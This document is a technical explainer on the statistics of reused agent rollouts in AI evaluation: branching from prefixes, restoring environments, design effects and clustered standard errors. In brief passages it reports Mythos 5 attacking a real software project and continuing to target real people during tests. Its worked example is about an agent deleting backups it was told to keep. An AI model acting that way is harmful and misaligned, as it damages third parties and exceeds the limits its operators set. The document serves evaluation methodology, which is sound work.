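# Statistics of Reused Rollouts and Transcripts in AI Evaluation

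## What is reused in an evaluation, and what is being estimated

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task in many steps. At each step it writes some text, takes an action and reads the result. Evaluators test agents to learn how often they succeed, or how often they do something harmful. A rollout, or run, is one execution of an agent on a task, from the first prompt to the end. The model picks its words partly at random, so two runs of the same task can end differently. Evaluators therefore want to know the behaviour rate, p, which is the probability that a fresh rollout shows the behaviour in question.

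Every run produces a transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests advanced models), describes a transcript as the log of an agent's activity on the task. It contains the instructions, the model's messages and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. If an evaluator cuts the transcript at some step, the part before the cut is a prefix, and the cut is the branch point. If the evaluator then restores the agent to that point and lets it go on, the new text and actions up to the end of the task form a continuation.

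Continuations take less compute than fresh rollouts, and one transcript can supply any number of them. But two hundred continuations of one prefix share everything that happened before the branch point, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. A prefix that someone has edited or taken from another model may also contain text that the evaluated model would never have written, which can shift the outcome rate itself.

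### The cost of a fresh run

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks. Its 21,730 rollouts often used hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) each, and cost about $40,000 in total, a little under two dollars per rollout. Longer tasks cost far more. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The most expensive model averaged $89.9 per task, and the whole study used about $100,000 of inference. Its main comparison had three rollouts for each pairing of model and task. With three rollouts, the measured rate of a yes-or-no behaviour can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Two hundred rollouts of a single task at $89.9 each would cost about $18,000.

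Developers also test the same agent repeatedly as they change it. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix, costs several hundred dollars, and that one pass over the related SWE-bench Multimodal costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. A development cycle can take dozens of passes.

Much of this money is spent on regenerating the same opening turns. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) point out in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* that repeated rollouts of customer-service tests begin with nearly identical logins and basic diagnostic questions. Restoring a saved state skips them. In their airline tasks, four full conversations per task used 715,000 tokens in total, while two full conversations and two branches used 658,000. That saving is only 8%, but it depends on where the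 branches start. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) explains that replaying a prefix means executing recorded actions without calling the model, so the evaluator pays the model provider only for what the agent does after the branch point, which is little if the branch starts late.

### Estimates and their errors

The estimand is the quantity that an estimate is meant to approach. An estimator is the procedure that turns data into an estimate, for example "run the agent n times and report the share of runs that show the behaviour". If the whole procedure were repeated many times with new data, the bias would be the difference between the average estimate and the estimand. The variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average, and its square root is the standard error, which has the same units as the estimate. More data of the same kind reduces the variance but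 not the bias.

For a yes-or-no behaviour the standard error has a simple form. A single run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and that score has variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent outcomes add, so the total over n runs has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a proportion divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. Since p is unknown, the evaluator puts in the observed share:

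$$\hat p = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Here k is the number of runs that showed the behaviour. If 40 of 200 runs showed it, the estimate is 0.20 and the standard error is √(0.16/200) ≈ 0.028. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 0.145 to 0.255. Halving its width would take four times as many runs.

The standard error formula is unreliable when the observed success rate is near 0 or 1. With 0 successes in 32 runs, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the true success rate is certain to be zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 0 to about 0.11 in that case.

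A more serious condition for adding variances is that the outcomes are independent, meaning that knowing some of them does not change the odds of the others. Evaluation data often violate this condition. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger imagined population, and warns against asking each question several times and pooling the answers as if they were separate draws. Ten answers to one hard question mostly repeat the same information, that the question is hard. Steps within a run have the same problem. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a study of how agents keep track of changing conditions, found that commands within an episode were not independent. It therefore computes confidence intervals with a bootstrap, a method that estimates error by redrawing the data at random thousands of times, and redraws whole episodes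 rather than single commands.

### Four ways to reuse a run

The simplest form of reuse is branching, which means restoring the state at a branch point, changing nothing, and letting the agent finish many times. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* to find where in a run coding agents fail. They rebuilt the computer's state at many points in a failed run, gave the agent its recorded messages with nothing added, and let it continue with a new random seed and the rest of its 100-step budget. For their main agent, they generated 15,576 continuations from 47 failed runs, about 331 per run.

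Branching also gives access to situations that fresh runs seldom reach. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares more efficient ways to process long histories. Most of its full runs spent little time near the limit of how much text the model could take in. It saved snapshots of runs whose history had grown to a chosen length, and continued from there with each method. Starting every method from the same snapshots makes the comparison fairer. But runs that ended before reaching the chosen length left no snapshot, so the results describe only runs that reach it.

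An evaluator can also edit the prefix before continuing, to see what the agent would have done if it had read or thought something else. AgentLens, a research tool documented in Dreadnode's *Resampling & Replay*, lets users rewrite the model's earlier messages, its tool outputs or its standing instructions. It then collects new responses without running any tools. After Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test, AISI edited a summary of the run so far to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

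After an edit, the model may be continuing text it would not have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text itself at that point, and off-policy if it would not have. Inserting a sentence written by a researcher is a typical off-policy edit. So is inserting a sentence that the same model wrote in a different context, though this case is easy to overlook.

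Evaluators also replay transcripts with a different model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes using an unreleased model to regenerate the replies in past conversations. Anthropic resumed the Mythos 5 incident from one point in its transcript. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays and three other models did so in 0 to 13%.

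Recombining finished runs requires no new model output. Shen and colleagues wanted to know what an agent would gain by giving up on a failing run and starting over with its remaining steps. They already had eight complete runs of each task, so they counted how many had succeeded within that many steps. For 30 failed runs where restarting looked worthwhile, these counts predicted a success rate of 0.45. When they actually restarted the agent 240 times, its success rate was 0.39. They had expected the prediction to be somewhat too high, because they had chosen restart points that looked good in the same eight runs. But chance alone could explain the gap, since the 95% interval for the actual rate minus the predicted rate runs from −0.15 to +0.04.

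### One prefix, one task, many tasks

These data can bear on three different estimands. The narrowest is the prefix value, V: the probability that a continuation from a given prefix h ends in the behaviour. The share of continuations that do so estimates it directly. Next comes the rate on the task, p, which is the value of the empty prefix, before the agent has done anything. At any later branch point the two are linked by an average over all the prefixes that fresh runs might reach there:

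$$p = \sum_h \Pr(h)\, V(h)$$

where Pr(h) is the chance that a fresh run arrives at prefix h. The widest is the average of p over a population of tasks, such as all the software bugs that an agent might meet at work.

Prefix values within one task can differ greatly. In a run on a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, Shen and colleagues got 9 successes in 32 continuations from one point. One step later, after a file search had turned the agent towards the wrong part of the code, they got 0 in 32. An estimate of V from either point would describe that point fairly but the task poorly. The 83% for Mythos 5 has the same limit, because it is a rate for runs that have already reached a certain point and doesn't measure how often fresh runs get there. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that holding a run's history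 fixed and starting over condition on different information, and so measure different things, even when researchers discuss them as answers to one question.

Tasks differ even more. Across the 150 tasks that Shen and colleagues sampled from SWE-bench Verified, their main agent succeeded in 68% of its runs, but hardly any task had a success rate near 68%. The agent succeeded in all eight runs on 77 tasks and in none on 28, and only 21 tasks had between two and six successes. Tasks also mattered most in a study by He and colleagues, where agents had to locate the right files in a code base. Most of the variation in outcomes came from differences between tasks, and little came from individual steps.

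Now suppose an evaluator draws one of those 150 tasks at random, picks one prefix from one run, and generates 331 continuations from it. This estimates V precisely, with a standard error of at most 0.5/√331, or 0.027. But the evaluator has a sample of only one task from which to estimate the population rate. About half the time, that task will be one the agent almost always solves, and about a fifth of the time, one it almost never solves. Another thousand continuations would make the estimate of V more precise but add no information about the other 149 tasks.

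Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a version of this distinction. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, the average over the fixed list of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, the average over the wider universe of similar questions. Both are estimated from the same data, but the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which questions were included in the test. In the comparison that accompanies NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Repeating the same questions can remove only part of the variance of the population estimate. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to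 1 across questions, unlimited repeats remove at most two-thirds of it, and only new questions can reduce the rest.

### An example with two kinds of prefix

An invented case shows the trouble in its simplest form. An agent has to free up disk space on a server, and the behaviour of interest is deleting backups that it was told to keep. By step 10, in a quarter of fresh runs, the agent has written that the backups look redundant. From any such prefix V = 0.5. In the other three quarters it has written nothing of the kind, and V = 0.1. The rate on the task is therefore

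$$p = 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.2$$

The evaluator knows none of this. She takes one finished run, cuts it at step 10 and generates 200 continuations.

| What the agent wrote by step 10 | Share of fresh runs | V | Typical result of 200 continuations | 95% interval from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backups look redundant | 0.25 | 0.5 | 100 deletions | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| Nothing about the backups | 0.75 | 0.1 | 20 deletions | 0.06 to 0.14 |

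Neither interval contains 0.2. To get an estimate of 0.2, she would need about 40 deletions, which is more than eight standard errors below 100 and nearly five above 20. With 2,000 continuations, the interval would be narrower but still centered near the wrong value.

Her 200 outcomes would give her no reason for suspicion, because they are independent given the prefix and scatter as independent outcomes should. If she splits them in half, the halves will agree within ordinary noise, and so will a second batch with fresh seeds. Shen and colleagues ran this kind of check on their own method by repeating sets of eight continuations at 30 branch points, and the median difference between the two rounds was 0.00. The check is a sensible test of whether an estimate of V is repeatable, but an evaluator who had mistaken V for p would also pass it.

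Her procedure is unbiased if she picked the run at random. If many evaluators did the same, about a quarter would report something near 0.5 and the rest something near 0.1. Their reports would average 0.2, the correct value for the task, but each report would be wrong. Their standard errors, about 0.035 for the first group and 0.021 for the second, measure the variation among continuations of one prefix and omit the variation that comes from the choice of prefix.

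## Restarting a run from the middle

To get 200 continuations from step 10, the evaluator in the disk-space example has to put the agent back at step 10 two hundred times. Her software saves the messages and the environment, meaning the files, programs and services the agent works with. It loads both into a fresh copy of the machine, checks that the copy matches the original, and lets the model continue with new random choices.

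DIVERT, the customer-service test system of Nakash and colleagues, saves an unusually complete record just before each turn of the simulated customer: the conversation, the agent's internal notes, the simulated customer's state, the tools' database, the step and token counts, and the random seed. To branch, it loads that record, resets the tools to match, and gives the agent a different customer message.

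DIVERT can keep the old seed because the new message already changes what follows. An evaluator who leaves the prefix unchanged needs a new seed for each continuation, because a fully repeatable setup would otherwise produce the same one every time. The environment needs new random draws too. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) studied a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. When every process started from one fixed seed, the original runs from 24 different states had only four distinct patterns of tool failures. Generating more continuations with the same pattern will not average out its effect on the results.

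### What makes a continuation valid

An agent's next moves depend on the environment s, the history h it can see, and its remaining budget b in steps, tokens or minutes, so the prefix value is a function of all three, V(s, h, b). A continuation is a valid sample of this value if it starts with the same s, h and b as the original run had at the branch point, uses the same model and settings, and makes new random draws from there on. If restoring the run changes s, h or b, the continuations estimate a different value.

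Random events from before the branch point are part of s and have to stay as they were. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) restarted simulated robots, some with noisy sensors. It gave each continuation the original run's sensor noise but fresh noise in the arm's movements.

### Three ways to rebuild the environment

A serialised snapshot is a copy of a program's variables saved to a file, as in DIVERT. This works well when the environment is a small program that the evaluator controls, though the programmer may forget to include a variable. In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) train agents to rewind their own mistakes, and use such snapshots for Minesweeper and a box-pushing puzzle.

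Coding agents usually work inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. An image of the container preserves its disk, and some tools also preserve the memory of running programs. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a method for training agents that operate graphical interfaces. The method saves the browser's memory this way, but restoring the saved state closes the network connections. According to the paper, its consistency tests do not prove that two states are fully equivalent.

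Re-execution repeats the recorded actions from a clean environment. Ye and colleagues use it for two text games whose software has no general way of saving. It requires that each action have the same effect every time and that any outside state can be reset. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering crashed training runs, notes that many actions are unsafe to repeat on a machine in an uncertain state because repeating them can duplicate lasting effects. Recordings can also be incomplete, and a forgotten environment variable or cached package can make a faulty one appear to work. *HerAgent* (2026), which sets up machines for coding agents, therefore accepts a setup only after rerunning its commands in a clean container.

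| Method | What it restores | Typical gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Serialised snapshot | The variables that the programmer chose to save | Variables outside that list |
| Container image | The disk and, with extra tools, running programs | Network connections, outside services |
| Re-execution | Whatever the recorded actions produce again | Random or time-dependent results, unrecorded changes |

The methods combine well. For tasks that change a whole machine, *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replays the recorded terminal session once, then saves the resulting machine with its live processes. Every later run starts from a copy of that saved machine, so any variation in the replay is the same for all of them.

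How much an evaluator needs to save depends on where the agent's work is. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, built a repair task that needed a database outside the code folder. New agents solved it in 4 of 5 attempts from a full snapshot, but in 0 of 5 from only the saved code changes, the same as from a clean start. On a task that involved only files, restoring the code changes or replaying the commands was enough, and agents succeeded in all four attempts.

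### What Inspect and RippleCP save

Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, can save a run at intervals so that a crash does not destroy hours of work. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, each checkpoint holds the agent's messages, selected folders (by default the user's home folder) and the record of events. It leaves out the memory of running programs, unfinished tool calls, effects outside the container and any folder named .cache. When Inspect restores the home folder, it reassigns every file there to the folder's owner, including files the agent created with administrator rights.

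An evaluator can use these checkpoints for branching, but Inspect's defaults suit crash recovery. Inspect takes a checkpoint only about every 500,000 tokens and deletes its checkpoints when an evaluation finishes successfully. The evaluator would have to set Inspect to save checkpoints more often and keep them, and she would have to list every folder that the task touches.

*RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026), a test system that measures how much recovery time a checkpoint saves, uses a lighter design that archives the agent's working files together with its transcript and the facts it has discovered. The average archive was 13.94 MB. Creating an archive took 4.38 seconds on average and restoring one took 9.69 seconds, although the slowest 5% of restorations took more than about 21 seconds. The first step of the coding runs took 172 seconds on average, much longer than a typical restoration.

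The archives are small partly because they omit the version-control folder, installed package environments, build and cache folders, running processes and open tool sessions. RippleCP uses the transcript to reconstruct what the agent sees. If the agent had started a test server, its messages would still describe the server as running after the restart, but the server would be gone. That combination of s and h would never occur in a fresh run. The RippleCP paper calls recovery "a re-derivation rather than a replay". Re-derivation is acceptable for measuring recovery time but riskier for estimating V.

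### Which way the errors push

When a restart loses some of the agent's earlier work, the success rate usually falls, as in the database task. The measured rate of harmful behaviour can rise or fall, depending on what was lost. If the agent had started a background program to upload stolen files, losing that program lowers the measured rate of theft, whereas losing a monitor that blocks uploads raises it.

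Time also passes between the original run and the restoration. Logins expire, files may carry new dates, and web pages change. Dreadnode warns that AgentLens, which can also restart a run with its tools active, cannot undo network requests or other effects outside the working folder. Changes since the original run can make success less likely, as when a login has expired, or more likely, as when someone has posted a solution online. The evaluator can freeze the clock and serve recorded pages, but a continuation may need a page that the original run never opened.

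Budget errors are more predictable. Let T be the number of further steps that the agent needs before it shows the behaviour. With b steps left,

$$V_b = \Pr(T \le b)$$

A larger b can only raise this probability if the agent acts the same way regardless of how many steps remain. Suppose a run has a limit of 100 steps and the evaluator branches at step 60. If 30% of continuations would succeed within the remaining 40 steps, and another 20% would need between 41 and 100, then V is 0.30. Resetting the step counter to zero gives an estimate of 0.50. Cutting the budget biases the estimate downward. If the agent can see how much budget it has left, it may hurry or take shortcuts, which makes the direction of the bias uncertain.

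Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured how much the step allowance for a continuation matters. Their robots had 220 steps per run, so a continuation from step t normally got 220 − t. They compared this with a fixed allowance equal to the length of a typical successful run, about 112 steps for one robot policy, which is more than the original run had left after step 108. With the fixed allowance, the last point from which the robot could still recover at least half the time moved 30 steps later in the median run, and the labels of 29 of 55 failed runs changed. These figures are approximate because the team ran the comparison before correcting a fault in some of the continuations.

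Inspect restores the main counters for tokens, cost, turns and time, but not those for limits that apply to only part of a run. Checkpoints from older versions resume with all usage at zero. Both faults give the agent extra budget.

The history can change too, for example if the software passes on a summary instead of the full messages. In the disk-space example, if the summary omits the agent's remark that the backups look redundant, the measured rate may fall from 0.5 towards 0.1. If it omits the instruction to keep the backups, the rate may rise. A summary is harmless only if the original agent would have worked from the same summary at that point.

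Some systems change the history on purpose. Ye and colleagues, in one of their text games, drop the earlier conversation and give the agent notes about the branch it has just abandoned. This may help the agent finish the task, but a fresh run would not have those notes.

Graviet and Shah's main experiment shows how such errors can accumulate. They gave each attempt at a task a million tokens, to spend either on three fresh runs or on one run and up to two restarts from its saved states. Fresh runs solved 17 of 25 cases and restarts solved 6 of 25. The restarted agents each had a smaller budget and none of the earlier conversation. In one case, a restarted agent used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh run used about 90,000. The researchers' software also sometimes chose poor states to return to, so the gap does not measure the effect of budget or history alone. In SWE-Residual,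 agents that inherited another agent's work without its history scored 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than from a clean start. That gap does not isolate the effect of missing history either, because the benchmark includes only inherited work that had already failed.

### Checking the restoration

A run restored without changes should reproduce the original. An evaluator can test the environment without the model by restoring it at the branch point, replaying the actions the agent originally took next, and comparing each result with the recording. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which rebuilds test environments from records of real coding work, scores its replays call by call in this way.

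A restored run has to be compared with the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored each of their 24 states five times, using snapshots whose contents were bit-for-bit identical. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not recorded how far the random number generator had advanced, so all five copies diverged in the same way. Saving that position removed every difference, and so did rebuilding the state by re-execution.

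This omission matters little for estimating V, since new continuations should have new random failures. But the same comparison among copies would also fail to reveal a lost database. Checking only final results would not have revealed the fault either, because the scripted agent retried each failed call until it worked, so the final grade never changed. In another environment, restoring a database file had no effect until the researchers cleared an old copy from memory, and the software gave no error message.

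RESCUE checks its robots by turning off all added noise, so that a restored run must repeat the original movements. All 3,000 seeded replays matched exactly. A stricter noise-free test then found a mismatch in what some robots observed, so the team corrected the software and regenerated the affected continuations.

Such exact checks are often impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers, so the evaluator has to compare rates instead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to one such model, and none of the four pairs of replies matched.

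The simplest comparison uses the empty prefix. She saves the agent before its first step, restores it many times, and compares the outcomes with those of ordinary fresh runs. Both groups should show the behaviour at rate p. The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If 40 of 200 fresh runs and 52 of 200 restored runs delete the backups, the difference is 0.06 with a standard error of 0.042. The 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.14, which is consistent with a perfect restoration but also with one that raises the deletion rate by 0.14. The evaluator should decide in advance how large an error she can accept. To get an interval of ±0.05 at these rates, she would need about 500 runs in each group.

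Restarting from the empty prefix reveals faults in the restarting software, but it can't reveal lost files or processes because the agent hasn't created any yet. To test restarts from a later point, an evaluator can take many fresh runs, cut each at step 10 and generate one continuation from each. Any run that ended before step 10 keeps its original outcome. The overall rate should again be p, because p is the average of V over the prefixes of fresh runs.

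### Runs that cannot be restored

Some saved runs cannot be restarted, and leaving them out is a form of selection. For example, Inspect will not restore a saved folder in which the agent has created a setuid program, which runs with its owner's privileges. Attackers use such programs to gain control of a machine, so in a security evaluation the excluded runs may be the ones closest to the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

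If a share r of runs can be restored, with average prefix value V₁, and the rest have average value V₀, then estimating p from the restorable runs alone gives a bias of

$$V_1 - p = (1-r)(V_1 - V_0)$$

Suppose 80% of runs restart and have V₁ = 0.1, while the other 20% have V₀ = 0.6. The true rate p is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20, but the estimate from the continuations alone is 0.10. If the evaluator knows nothing about the missing runs, she can only bound p between 0.08 and 0.28. The lower bound assumes that none of the missing runs would show the behaviour, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would.

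Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend reporting how many restorations were attempted and how many failed. The evaluator can often also correct for the failures, because she knows how every original run ended. If she picked the runs at random, and whether a run restarts depends only on its state at the branch point, she can use the original outcomes of the runs that failed to restart to estimate V₀. Substituting these outcomes for the missing continuations removes the bias, although each such run then supplies only one outcome.

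## Variance and error bars when continuations share a prefix

Suppose the evaluator in the disk-space example starts 20 fresh runs instead of one, cuts each at step 10 and generates 10 continuations from each. Of her 200 outcomes, 40 are deletions, so her estimate is 0.20, which matches the true rate. The formula for independent runs gives a standard error of 0.028, but the true standard error is larger, at 0.046, because the 10 outcomes from each run share a history.

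### Where the variance comes from

Let n be the number of prefixes and m the number of continuations from each. The prefixes come from separate fresh runs, so they are independent. For prefix i, the evaluator records V̂ᵢ, the share of continuations that show the behaviour. She estimates p by averaging the n shares.

A share can differ from p because the run happened to reach a prefix with a high or low value, and also because m continuations measure that value imperfectly. The law of total variance adds the two effects:

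$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_i) = \mathrm{Var}(V) + \frac{E[V(1-V)]}{m}$$

Here E means the average over the prefixes that fresh runs reach. V(1 − V) is the variance of one outcome from a prefix with value V. Averaging n independent shares divides everything by n:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{n} + \frac{E[V(1-V)]}{nm}$$

In the example, a quarter of the prefixes have V = 0.5 and the rest have V = 0.1, around an average of 0.2. So

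$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = 0.25 \times 0.3^2 + 0.75 \times 0.1^2 = 0.03$$

$$E[V(1-V)] = 0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.09 = 0.13$$

With 20 prefixes and 10 continuations each, the variance is 0.03/20 + 0.13/200 = 0.00215, which gives a standard error of 0.046. More continuations from the same prefixes would reduce only the second term, so even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 0.039. Doubling the number of prefixes would halve both terms.

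The formula assumes that each prefix comes from a different run. Prefixes cut from one run at two different steps have correlated values, which adds a covariance term.

### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

The between-prefix variance of 0.03 and the within-prefix variance of 0.13 add up to 0.16, which is p(1 − p), the variance of a single outcome. The intraclass correlation (ICC), written ρ, is the share of this total that lies between prefixes:

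$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + E[V(1-V)]} = \frac{0.03}{0.16} = 0.1875$$

ρ is also the correlation between two outcomes from the same prefix. If ρ is 0, all prefixes have the same value, and 200 continuations are as informative as 200 fresh runs. If ρ is 1, each prefix determines the outcome, so ten continuations of the same prefix are no more informative than one.

Writing the variance in terms of ρ gives

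$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. In the example it is 1 + 9 × 0.1875 = 2.69, so the variance is 2.69 times what 200 independent runs would give. Dividing 200 by 2.69 gives an effective sample size (ESS) of about 74. The true standard error is √2.69, or 1.64, times the naive one.

The ESS of a single prefix never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 5.3 here, however large m becomes. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), an analysis of multi-step reasoning, gives a similar example in which ρ = 0.2 and 500 rollouts from one starting point are worth only 5 independent ones. The limit can be much lower. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports ICCs between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark when language models rated the same item ten times, so the ten ratings were worth between 1.07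 and 1.81 independent ones.

Prefixes often contribute different numbers of continuations, for example because some restorations fail. *SIPO* (2026), a method for training search agents on trees of branching runs, gives the general formula. With N outcomes in total and m_c from prefix c, the design effect of the plain average is

$$1 + \rho\left(\frac{\sum_c m_c^2}{N} - 1\right)$$

If ten of the evaluator's prefixes had 19 continuations each and the other ten had one each, she would still have 200 outcomes, but the design effect would rise to 4.2 and the ESS would fall to 48. This formula gives every outcome equal weight, so weighted samples need a further correction.

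### Later branch points have higher ICCs

At the start of a task, all runs share the empty prefix, so V = p for every run, Var(V) = 0 and ρ = 0. At the end, each run has either shown the behaviour or not, so V is 1 or 0, Var(V) = p(1 − p) and ρ = 1.

Between these extremes ρ can only rise or stay level. The value of a prefix at step t is the average of the values of its possible extensions to step t + 1. Replacing each prefix by its extensions can therefore spread the values out but cannot bring them closer together:

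$$\mathrm{Var}(V_{t+1}) = \mathrm{Var}(V_t) + E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(V_{t+1} \mid h_t)\bigr]$$

Suppose that by step 15 half of the agents that called the backups redundant have begun to prepare the deletion and have V = 0.9. The other half have moved on and have V = 0.1, like all the other agents. The average is still 0.2, but Var(V) is now 0.07 and ρ has risen from 0.19 to 0.44. Ten continuations from each of 20 prefixes would have an ESS of only about 40.

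Measurements also show that the shared prefix fixes more of the outcome variance when the branch point comes later. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, moved the branch point through an agent's reasoning and found that the share of variance already fixed rose from 0.66 to 0.78, 0.84 and then 0.87. *SIPO* reports ICCs of 0.385, 0.464, 0.550 and 0.594 at four successive branching depths in 512 trees of search runs. The estimate for the deepest level is rough (95% interval 0.41 to 0.77). The training method also chose where the trees branched, so the figures may not hold for branch points that an evaluator fixes in advance.

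Outcomes can still vary when continuations branch very late. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes an experiment on AgentClinic, a test in which agents gather evidence and then give a medical diagnosis. Regenerating only the final diagnosis usually reproduced the original outcome, but for weaker agents the result was close to a coin flip in a substantial minority of runs.

How early two transcripts start to differ is a poor guide to the ICC. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that, in one setting, the median first difference between runs came at the fifth token. But runs with different wording can have the same chance of success, and only differences in V raise the ICC.

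### How many continuations per prefix

Prefixes are more informative than continuations but usually cost more. Let each prefix cost c_h and each continuation c_c, so that a budget B pays for n = B/(c_h + m c_c) prefixes. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)(c_h + m\,c_c)$$

where σ_b² is the between-prefix variance Var(V), and σ_w² is the within-prefix variance E[V(1 − V)]. When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on m. One of them, mσ_b²c_c, grows with m, and the other, σ_w²c_h/m, shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives the best number of continuations:

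$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} \times \frac{c_h}{c_c}}$$

Suppose that reaching step 10 costs 9 units and finishing from there costs 1. Then m* = √(0.13/0.03 × 9), or about 6.2. A budget of 300 units allows the following choices:

| Continuations per prefix, m | Prefixes, n | Outcomes | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.0053 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 0.0029 | 0.054 |
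| 6 | 20 | 120 | 0.0026 | 0.051 |
| 11 | 15 | 165 | 0.0028 | 0.053 |
| 21 | 10 | 210 | 0.0036 | 0.060 |
| 51 | 5 | 255 | 0.0065 | 0.081 |
| 291 | 1 | 291 | 0.0304 | 0.174 |

The row with m = 1 amounts to 30 ordinary fresh runs. Six continuations per prefix halve the variance on the same budget, and fresh runs alone would need about 620 units to match that. The last row has the most outcomes but by far the least precise estimate. Anything from 3 to 11 continuations per prefix keeps the standard error within about 7% of the minimum, so a rough guess at the ICC is good enough for planning.

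Branching saves money only when s, the share of a run's cost that comes before the branch point, is greater than ρ. Otherwise the formula gives an m* of 1 or less. In the example s is 0.9 and ρ is 0.19, so branching saves a good deal. If an agent's first few steps mostly determine the outcome, ρ may already exceed s, and the evaluator should spend her budget on fresh runs.

A prefix also takes less work when the evaluator already has a stock of finished runs, because she only has to restore it. She should then use every run in the stock before taking a second continuation from any of them. Each run's original ending can count as one of its m outcomes, provided she chose the branch point without looking at how the run ended.

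### Computing the error bar from the data

So far the variances came from known values of V. An evaluator has only counts. Suppose that her 20 prefixes gave these results:

| Deletions out of 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prefixes | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 40 deletions in 200 continuations. To get an error bar she can use the clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. Each outcome s deviates from the overall average s̄. The method adds up the deviations within each cluster, squares each cluster's sum, and adds the squares:

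$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c \Bigl(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar s)\Bigr)^2}$$

Squaring the sum of a cluster's deviations produces the product of every pair of them. If outcomes in the same cluster tend to agree, these products are mostly positive and the standard error is larger than the naive one. If the outcomes are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error is close to the naive one.

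In the example, an average prefix has 2 deletions, so the deviations for a prefix with 7 sum to 5, which contributes 25 when squared. The squares total 82, giving a standard error of √82/200 = 0.045. With few clusters, this estimate is slightly too small on average, so it is commonly multiplied by √(n/(n − 1)), which gives 0.046. The formula does not require the ICC, and it also works for clusters of different sizes.

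Miller computed naive and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each text passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On MGSM, which contains each maths problem in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which by the design effect formula implies an ICC of about 0.28. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, the ratio was only 1.10.

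The evaluator can instead use the bootstrap, provided that she resamples whole prefixes. In each round she draws 20 prefixes with replacement from her 20, keeps all ten continuations of each, and computes the deletion rate. The interval spans the middle 95% of these rates. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a function that resamples whole clusters in this way.

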